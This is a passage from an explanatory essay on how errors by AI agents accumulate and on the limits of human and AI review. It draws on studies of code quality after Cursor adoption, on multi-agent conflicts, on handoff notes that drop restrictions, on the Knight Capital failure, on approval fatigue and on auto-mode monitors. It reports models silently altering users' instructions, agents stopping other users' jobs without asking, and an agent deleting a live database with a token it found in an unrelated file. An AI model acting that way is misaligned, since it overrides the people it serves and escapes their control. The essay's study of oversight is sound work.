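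Other features of the test may make the models look better than they are. In about one step in six, a model carried out only part of the instruction, which usually makes the edit easier to reverse. The score measures only whether the content survives, so a poor edit can score well if the model undoes it.

The newest models in the test date from early 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. These would probably score higher on DELEGATE-52, though there seem to be no published results for them. The score rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, and the versions tested were released 16 months apart.

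Newer models still make unrequested changes to documents without telling the user. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 43% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 30%, while the other 13 models averaged 6%. A leading model can therefore introduce errors that the next person to use the document has no reason to suspect. The study tested first drafts, so it doesn't show how these changes build up over repeated edits.

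### Faster coding, and more code to maintain

Software is the best-documented case of a shared object that agents keep changing. Public projects keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can compare the code before and after a team adopts an AI tool.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can change many files at once. The study identified 806 open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that had added a Cursor settings file, and used the date of that file as the adoption date. Most adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025.

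Projects that adopt a new tool may already be growing faster than others. To account for this, He and colleagues used each project's earlier activity to estimate its chance of adopting Cursor. They then matched each adopter to non-adopters with a similar chance and the same main programming language, which gave them 1,380 comparison projects.

They then used a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares the change in adopting projects with the change expected from the comparison group. If warnings rose by 56% in the adopters and would otherwise have risen by 20%, the estimated effect would be 1.56/1.20 − 1, or 30%. The design removes the effects of fixed differences between projects and of trends that affect all of them. It assumes that, without adoption, the adopters would have changed in the same way as similar projects. The two groups' earlier trends were close enough to make that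 plausible, but nobody can test it directly.

Lines of code added rose three- to fivefold in the first month, but this gain was gone after two months. Two measures of code quality got worse and stayed worse. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42%.

Part of the rise in warnings comes from having more code. A project with twice as many lines will tend to have about twice as many warnings, even if the new code is no worse than the old. In a second analysis that accounted for the size of the code base, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. An agent at the refund desk would likewise make more errors if it decided more cases at the same error rate. Someone still has to deal with the extra warnings.

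More complex code takes longer to change, which could explain part of why the speed gain disappeared. He and colleagues found that higher complexity led to less new code in the following month, but they estimate that complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel the whole gain. They think it more likely that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and used it less. In months when developers were still updating their Cursor settings, output remained higher, and warnings and complexity also rose more.

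The model of standing errors would predict this combination of a brief gain and lasting damage. The extra output lasts only while people are using the tool, but the code they added remains in the project until someone simplifies or removes it.

### Autonomous agents and written guidance

A later study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), applied the same method to agents that work more independently and submit finished changes for a project to accept. It covered 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI code editor use and 117 that had used one. Most had adopted agents in mid-2025.

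The speed gain lasted only in the first group, whose projects were still adding about 50% to 110% more lines than expected in the months after adoption. The second group's output rose briefly, then fell below the expected level. Complexity increased in both groups.

Such averages can hide large differences between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same projects and divided them by whether they had written guidance for AI tools, such as coding standards or rules about what an agent must not do. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity increased about twice as much in those without guidance as in those with it.

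| Projects | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +29% | +30% | +42% | He and colleagues |
| Adopted agents, no earlier AI editor | +77% | +18% | +35% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| Adopted agents after an AI editor | −6%* | +19%* | +43% | Agarwal and colleagues |
| No earlier AI editor, no written guidance | +48% | +24% | +53% | Denisov-Blanch and colleagues |
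| No earlier AI editor, written guidance | +69% | +14% | +27% | Denisov-Blanch and colleagues |

*Not statistically significant.

Guidance might itself explain why the projects that had it lost less quality. They added at least as much code as projects without it, so slower growth doesn't explain the difference. A rule requiring agents to run the project's checks before submitting a change, for example, could prevent some warnings.

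But the timing makes this hard to establish. Among the projects with guidance and no earlier AI editor, only 3.8% had written any guidance before they adopted an agent. Some may have added it in response to quality problems, which would make guidance look less useful than it is. Teams that write guidance may also review changes more carefully or use better models, which would make it look more useful. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test. Since guidance is often only a few pages long, a team could reasonably try it before there is stronger evidence, as long as it keeps measuring quality.

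### What comparisons between projects can't settle

None of these studies assigned tools to projects at random. A team may adopt an agent just as it starts building a large new feature, which would add code and complexity even without AI. Matching projects on past activity can't account for such a plan. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, complexity in the projects that had already used an AI editor was unusually high two months before they adopted agents, so the agents can't have caused all of the difference.

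The three studies are also less independent than they might appear from the table. They share several researchers and nearly the same method, and the last two use the same set of projects.

Some developers in the comparison groups also used AI. Developers can use a chatbot or code-completion tool without leaving a trace in a project, so the studies estimate the effect of adding Cursor or an agent to whatever AI tools they already used. The records also don't show how much of the new code AI wrote.

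Warnings and complexity are also only indirect measures of harm. Some warnings are false alarms, and the studies did not count software failures or the hours people spent on repairs. Complex code is a burden mainly because people have to read it, so complexity may matter less if agents become able to maintain such code reliably.

Results may differ in companies. Half of the Cursor projects had three or fewer contributors, and volunteers can easily drop a tool or skip a review. A company with required reviews and a paid maintenance team might repair more of the damage. It might also keep using a tool that volunteers would have abandoned, and so add more code that needs repair.

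The studies also can't show whether the damage levels off, because they report effects for only about six months after adoption. In the agent projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity was 21% above its expected level in the month of adoption and about 49% above it five months later. It could be approaching a ceiling, or it could keep rising for years. The refund shop's error count after 100 days didn't settle the question either, because it was about 5,200 with or without a limit on daily repairs. A team can tell which is happening in its own work by tracking known faults and repairs each week. If repairs have stopped rising while the number of open faults keeps growing, the team has probably reached its repair limit and needs to add repair time or slow the agent down.

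## When do many small actions add up to a large harm?

Refund work looks low-stakes because a typical wrong refund costs $20 and is easy to reverse. Thousands of refunds can still do great harm if one is far worse than the rest, if a single fault repeats faster than anyone can stop it, or if actions that are acceptable one by one conflict with each other.

### One disaster in a million

Suppose that one of the refund agent's actions in a million ends in disaster, such as publishing the customer database, and that each disaster costs $1 million. If every action carries the same small risk q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in n actions is

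1 − (1 − q)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−nq)

When n equals 1/q, this chance is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The table gives the chance for the agent and for one expert, assuming both have the same risk per action.

| Time | Agent's actions | Agent's chance of a disaster | Expert's chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4,000 | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 25 days | 100,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 250 days | 1 million | 63% | 1% |
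| 750 days | 3 million | 95% | 3% |

The agent is more exposed only because it takes more actions. A team of 100 experts with the same risk per action would be just as exposed.

At 4,000 actions a day, a one-in-a-million chance per action of a $1 million disaster adds $4,000 to the expected daily loss. The 120 routine errors cost $2,400 in total. The agent's net value falls from $17,600 to $13,600 a day.

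An average error rate hides this because it counts a disaster the same as any other error. Including disasters raises the agent's rate only from 3% to 3.0001%. Another agent with a 5% error rate and no disasters would look much worse, but it would lose an average of $4,000 a day, compared with $6,400 for the first agent.

Records of past losses can be just as misleading. There is a 67% chance that 100 days of records contain no disaster, in which case the average error seems to cost $20. The true average, including disasters, is about $53.

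The shop would also have trouble measuring the disaster rate. The expected loss would be only $400 a day if the rate were one in ten million, but at one in 100,000 it would be $40,000 a day, and the agent would not be worth using. A test of 1,000 cases would probably show no disasters at either rate.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate such risks from a limited test. For each test query, the method estimates the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful output. It then fits a line through the ten queries with the highest probabilities and extends that line to predict how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce that output. Because the forecast rests on only ten queries, it is sensitive to which ones happen to be in the test. The method also can't help much with a type of disaster that nobody thought to test for.

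Other industries set separate targets for severe failures. Rabanser and colleagues point out that aviation sorts risks into tiers and assigns explicit probabilities to them. The refund shop could likewise accept errors in 3% of refunds but require that fewer than one action in 100 million expose the database. That would cut the expected loss from disasters to below $40 a day. The shop could hardly confirm such a low rate by testing, because the desk would need 68 years to take 100 million actions. The shop would have to rely mainly on restricting what the agent can reach.

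### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A fault can also cause a disaster through small losses alone if it repeats quickly enough. This happened on August 1, 2012 to Knight Capital, a brokerage that accounted for about 10% of trading in US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events. It is a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. The system that failed was conventional software that followed fixed rules.

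Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares bought or sold so that it would stop once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program but did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

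In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that the customers' orders were complete. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

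The average trade was for about 100 shares and cost Knight about $115. The loss from a repeating fault is roughly

loss = actions per minute × loss per action × minutes until it stops

Knight made about 89,000 unwanted trades a minute, so each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average. At the refund desk, an expert who misread the returns policy and got every case wrong would cost the shop $800 a day, while an agent with the same misunderstanding would cost it $80,000. A supervisor therefore has less time to notice a fault when the agent is faster.

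Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

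Engineers trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), an SEC rule against this kind of failure, already required brokers to have controls that limit the financial risk of their access to exchanges. These controls had to block orders that would take the firm past a preset capital limit, were clearly wrong in price or size, or appeared to be duplicates.

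Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were building up, but it had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. At the average pace that morning, the unwanted positions grew by more than $2 million every second. An automatic stop at the limit could have ended the trading almost at once, whereas a person would have struggled to react in time even with a perfect display. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a control would have revealed that 212 incoming orders were producing millions of outgoing ones.

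Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later that year, another part of the firm traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could also send bad orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

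### Acceptable actions that conflict

Power Peg's trades were plainly wrong, so a check on individual orders might have caught them. But some harm comes from actions that would each pass a check. Suppose the refund agent may give a $10 credit to any customer whose parcel is late. If a courier strike delays 4,000 parcels, the agent can give away $40,000 in a day with an error rate of zero, because every credit follows the policy.

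Several agents that share something can cause similar trouble, particularly if each works for a different person. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad outcomes for everyone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a version of this concern in 77 simulated scenarios across four settings. It compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other.

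In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their changes added to a shared code base before a deadline, but there wasn't enough capacity to test all the changes. In a third, a clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. In the last, a group placed a shared food order or booked a trip, and one member had a special request.

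| Setting | What the score measures | Model | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes | Value of changes added, as a share of the best possible | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and routine patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
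| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group orders, the single agent honored the special request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, especially in larger teams. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Larger teams also tended to score lower when they spent more of the budget on jobs they didn't finish. Each agent had information about how much its own user's jobs mattered, but no one was responsible for ranking all the jobs.

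At the clinic, Claude Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a day after the deadline instead of moving a routine appointment. Leaving that appointment in place may seem considerate to the routine patient, but it delayed the urgent one.

In the group orders, the member's request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages. Claude Opus 5 honored the request in 73% of the reruns with this rule, compared with 46% of those without it.

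Some of the agents' actions were unacceptable even on their own. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a supervisor who looked only at the group's total score would have missed the problem.

Separate agents don't have to do worse than a single agent. When the clinic agents had clearer instructions, such as always finding an urgent patient a same-day visit, the Claude Opus 5 team succeeded 95.3% of the time, more often than the single agent. In the computing setting, adding an agent to lead the team raised scores at every team size.

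The scenarios were simulations designed to make users' requests conflict, so they don't indicate how often this happens in practice. The losses were mostly unfinished jobs and missed appointments, not catastrophes. But the scenarios show why a supervisor should measure the result for the whole group as well as check each agent's work against its user's instructions.

### How a warning turns into a detail

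An agent can take a severe action during routine work if it loses track of a restriction or misunderstands what the action will affect. So a disaster rate of one in a million may not be too high, even for a refund agent, which has no reason to publish a database.

Restrictions can get lost when one agent passes work to another. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied this with simulated three-stage office tasks. A reviewer with the full record identified a step that had to happen before the work could go ahead, such as a security approval. A model then wrote a handoff note. Another agent, without access to the full policy, chose an action based mainly on the note.

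In one example, the task was to send a summary to an outside company, and the required approval was missing. The reviewer noticed this, but the handoff note described the approval as a formality that should not delay the work, and the last agent tried to send the summary.

The reviewer correctly identified the restriction in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment. When the note kept the restriction intact, the last agent never chose a forbidden action. When the note left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, it weakened or lost the restriction in 77% of runs, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 61%. When the work passed through several rounds of summarizing, 97% of notes weakened or lost the restriction, and 32% of runs ended in a forbidden action.

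To test whether the notes caused the forbidden actions, Sun and colleagues took 64 notes, most of them damaged, and ran each one twice. The last agent chose a forbidden action 85% of the time. When they added the full restriction back to the same notes, the agent never did. Telling the agent to check for authorization also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but the notes remained damaged and could still mislead the next agent that used them.

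These percentages don't estimate how often real agents break rules, because the researchers chose handoffs that were likely to weaken a restriction and told the last agent to trust the note and not to stop for a mere caveat. The experiment does show that a correct warning early in a job may not protect the later steps. At the refund desk, "do not pay until the fraud team clears this account" could become "fraud check pending" in a summary, and the next agent might pay.

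### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 Cursor, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing.

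The agent found that a login credential didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. A single command deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

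The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's later account of its reasons may be inaccurate, but this one fits the events. The same command would probably have done little harm on a volume that held only test data.

Railway's account puts more weight on the design of its system. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used an older interface for programs, which deleted volumes immediately. Crane complained that Railway did not let customers limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token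 did not make this option clear.

The damage was temporary. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers spent a Saturday serving people whose bookings had disappeared. Railway then recovered the data from separate disaster backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that this took about 30 minutes once Crane had reached Railway's chief executive. Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions by programs.

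The agent's task gave little indication of how much damage the agent could do. The damage depended on the token it found and on whether Railway could undo the deletion. A supervisor judging the stakes of an agent's work should therefore list everything the agent can reach, including passwords left in unrelated files, and ask what the worst single command could do.

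## Can people, or other AI agents, review every action?

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each of the refund agent's 4,000 daily decisions, reviewing takes 133 hours a day, or about 17 full-time reviewers. Two minutes is quick compared with the 12 minutes the shop's expert spends on each case, at 40 cases in an eight-hour day. If reviewers worked through every case from the beginning, they would need just as long as the expert, and the shop would again need a team of 100 experts.

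Routine errors alone hardly justify even the quick version of review. They cost $2,400 a day, so preventing all of them would save $141 a day per reviewer, or about $18 an hour. If the agent also carries a one-in-a-million risk of publishing the customer database, the most review could save rises to $376 a day per reviewer. But review prevents such a disaster only if the reviewer checks the action before it happens and recognizes the danger.

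### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Suppose the shop hires ten reviewers, who can check 2,400 cases a day. The other 1,600 cases join a queue each day. After 30 days, 48,000 cases are waiting, and a new one will wait 20 days for review.

Under *prior approval*, a person must approve each action before it takes effect, so customers wait for their refunds and the agent works no faster than its reviewers. If review comes afterward, refunds go out at once, but errors go uncorrected for weeks. If reviewers skip old cases to keep up, the shop reviews only 60% of decisions, regardless of its policy, without anyone having decided which ones to review.

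Having barely enough reviewers also causes delays. A team of 17 can check 4,080 cases a day. If a sale brings in 4,800 cases on one day, 720 are left unchecked. The team can normally check only 80 more cases a day than arrive, so it takes nine days to clear the backlog.

Anthropic's search for security flaws in open-source software has produced two such queues. The company's Claude models find possible flaws, outside security firms check some of them, and the maintainers of each project decide what to fix. The table gives the totals from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard.

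| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review (included above) | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

Candidate vulnerabilities wait first for outside review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that about 6,000 candidates had been reviewed in six months and that human capacity was the bottleneck. At that rate, about 1,000 a month, reviewing the remaining 31,600 would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new.

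The second queue is for repairs. In a critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck calculated that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. The dashboard shows more fixes, 629, but that is still only 12% of the flaws reported.

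VulnCheck overstates part of its criticism by treating all 37,966 findings as reported, when most are unchecked candidates. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also points out that the public figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Patches take time, so a low count partly reflects how recent many of the reports are.

Anthropic can shorten the first queue by sending findings to maintainers without outside review, but then the maintainers have to check them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

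### Rare errors are easy to miss

Even with enough reviewers, many errors can get through. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the *low-prevalence effect*.

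A more accurate agent therefore makes its reviewers less effective, but fewer errors still get past them. With those miss rates, 35 errors per 1,000 decisions would get past review if half the decisions were wrong, and three would if 1% were wrong. In the second case, though, the reviewers would check 1,000 decisions to catch seven errors.

Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show the low-prevalence effect, according to studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Inattention is one cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for rare or common targets, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

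Attempts to stop people from missing rare targets have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven experiments that tested changes such as pairing up searchers and forcing them to slow down. The only change that helped was adding occasional bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but this also led to more false alarms.

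These experiments used images, and checking a refund against a written policy is a different task. A reviewer who has to enter the delivery date before approving a refund is less likely to overlook it than a shape in an X-ray. We therefore don't know how large the effect would be for refund reviewers, but they would see about 32 correct decisions for every wrong one.

### What it costs to keep reviewers careful

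The Wharton School's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes a related problem with paying reviewers, identified by Wharton researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. An employer usually can't see how carefully someone reviews, only whether the results turn out right. If the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything looks almost as good as a careful one.

A simplified version shows how quickly the cost grows. Suppose that a careful check finds every error but costs the reviewer effort worth e. The shop pays w for each case that turns out right and nothing for one that turns out wrong. A careful reviewer gains w − e per case, and one who approves everything gains w(1 − p) on average, where p is the agent's error rate. Careful review is the better choice for the reviewer only if

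w ≥ e/p

The table takes e as 10 cents and uses the refund desk's loss of $20 per error.

| Agent's error rate | Pay needed per correct case | Loss per case that perfect review would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 3% | $3.33 | $0.60 |
| 1% | $10.00 | $0.20 |
| 0.1% | $100.00 | $0.02 |

The shop gains from paying for careful review at a 10% error rate, but at 3% the review would cost more than five times as much as the errors. Bastani and Cachon call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. They argue that a firm may rationally delay adopting a better AI system, use it without review and accept the failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

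Paying a bonus for each error caught would be much cheaper. The bonus would still have to be e/p, but the shop would pay it only on the wrong cases, so the average cost would stay at 10 cents per case. Someone would have to confirm each catch, though, and a large bonus would tempt reviewers to flag doubtful cases. There is some evidence that such rewards work. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, although rarity still affected performance more than reward did.

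The table also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Many people take pride in careful work, and a manager can test them with known errors. But neither pride nor pay helps a reviewer know where to look. Review takes less work when the agent's errors fall into a recognizable category, such as gift-card purchases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from an online fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, and the best policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones.

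Reviewers may also lose the skill to judge an AI system's work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people learn to judge work by doing it, and that an AI system takes that practice away. A reviewer who hasn't decided a refund case in two years may no longer notice what is missing from one.

### How people respond to approval requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before each command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless.

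In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one request partway through each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and they were not working on their own projects. People protecting their own files might do better. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline, since the stakes were just as low at the start of a session as at the end. Anthropic was also arguing for a product that replaces most of these requests, so an independent study would be useful.

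Sixty-two percent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

People respond differently when the agent presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of those rejections are probably about the design of the work rather than its safety, but they still suggest that users read plans. One plan covers many commands, so it takes less time to review than a long series of separate requests, and it lets the user see what the commands are for.

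Experienced users rely less on approval and interrupt more. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each action beforehand, which leaves them little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

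The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more cautious and describes the increase in interruptions as small. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The study doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed. Someone also has to be watching to interrupt, which is realistic for a programmer with one agent but not for a supervisor with 4,000 refunds.

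### What a person in the loop needs

Companies and regulators often promise to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person can approve, correct or stop an automated system. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that this person is usually given the means to intervene without the conditions that make intervening useful. They list four parts of effective oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it is doing, being able to direct it, and stepping in while there is still time. A pause button provides only the last, and it doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

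Finding out what an agent did can take far longer than two minutes. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The answer was two words long, but the agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read it.

Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a faulty method. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result passed the automatic check, but a less typical fly would have given a wrong answer.

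The same laboratory also had a way to make review faster. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so a researcher could plot the two movements and see at a glance whether the data made sense. But the curves would still look right if an agent shifted all the labels by one video frame. At the refund desk, a reviewer who saw the order date, the policy clause and the amount together could similarly check for common errors quickly, but could still miss an error in the order record itself.

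Passi and Singh also object that reviewers take the blame when oversight is only nominal. A person who clicks "approve" 4,000 times a day becomes responsible for every mistake without having had a real chance to prevent it. They borrow the term *moral crumple zone* for this person, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility by providing readable records and giving reviewers enough time, training and authority.

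Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory and from published examples, so it doesn't show how often oversight fails in this way. But it fits the approval experiment, in which people mostly didn't refuse a dangerous command when they had a clear chance to.

### Where prior approval still makes sense

Prior approval is worth the delay for the few actions that can't be undone. Once a company has sent the wrong email or published its customer database, later review can only limit the consequences. At the rate in Anthropic's sample of customer traffic, the refund agent would take 32 irreversible actions a day. One person could review each for ten minutes and finish in under five and a half hours.

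Reviewers would probably also pay more attention to each request if there were fewer of them. Testers refused dangerous commands more often early in a session. A specific question, such as whether a command will delete the live database or a test copy, also gives the reviewer something to look up. Errors would still be rare, though. If 3% of the 32 actions were wrong, the reviewer would see about one error a day.

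Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automated check is on. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends expanding an agent's authority one type of action at a time and always requiring approval for some actions. Jarmak also warns that an action can still be possible after a review records its rejection. Approval works only if the system that carries out the action enforces it. PocketOS had banned destructive commands only in its agent's instructions, which nothing enforced.

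### AI reviewers can cover everything

An AI reviewer can check all 4,000 refunds, and check the last as thoroughly as the first. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reads each proposed action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the approval experiment, and its performance didn't decline during a session.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't make people safe, but notes that auto mode would still have let through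 11% of the dangerous commands.

Adding a human reviewer to the automated one would have helped very little. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943 of the 1,053 commands. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

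Two AI systems may share even more blind spots. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 89% of the refund agent's errors, the rate from that experiment. If it misses errors at random, 13 of the 120 daily errors remain. But if 40 of the errors come from an ambiguous clause in the returns policy that the reviewer misreads in the same way as the agent, it catches only 71 of the other 80, and 49 remain. A second AI reviewer with the same misunderstanding would only reduce that to 41.

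The reviewer will also reject some correct refunds. If it flags 1% of the 3,880 correct decisions, that adds 39 false alarms a day. With the 71 real errors, a person would have 110 flagged cases to check, which takes less than four hours at two minutes each. Most of the remaining errors would be ones that both AI systems considered correct.

### Research that outran its readers

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) had groups of ordinary coding agents both produce and review research. They gave the agents a field or topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers, 22 of them complete drafts, and eight proposed programs of laboratory experiments.

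On the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. One person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review all 53 items at three working days each. This is an estimate, and three days is short for checking a long mathematical paper. The agents' subscriptions cost $800 a month.

Every result had to pass a review by an agent with no memory of the work. In one project, agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. The reviews missed that the program checking the certificates had accepted invalid steps, but a later audit by other agents caught it. After repairs and a new run, the total was 203.

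Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked themselves. They also say that agents had found every known error before any person looked. The number of remaining errors is unknown, because no one independently reviewed the whole collection. For some results, a computer checked formal proofs step by step, which confirms that the reasoning in those proofs is valid. But the researchers had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the claims in the drafts.

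To make the reviews more independent, they had one company's models check the work of another's. They expect this to reduce shared errors without eliminating them, and cite a finding that nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 under the formula for correlated voters.

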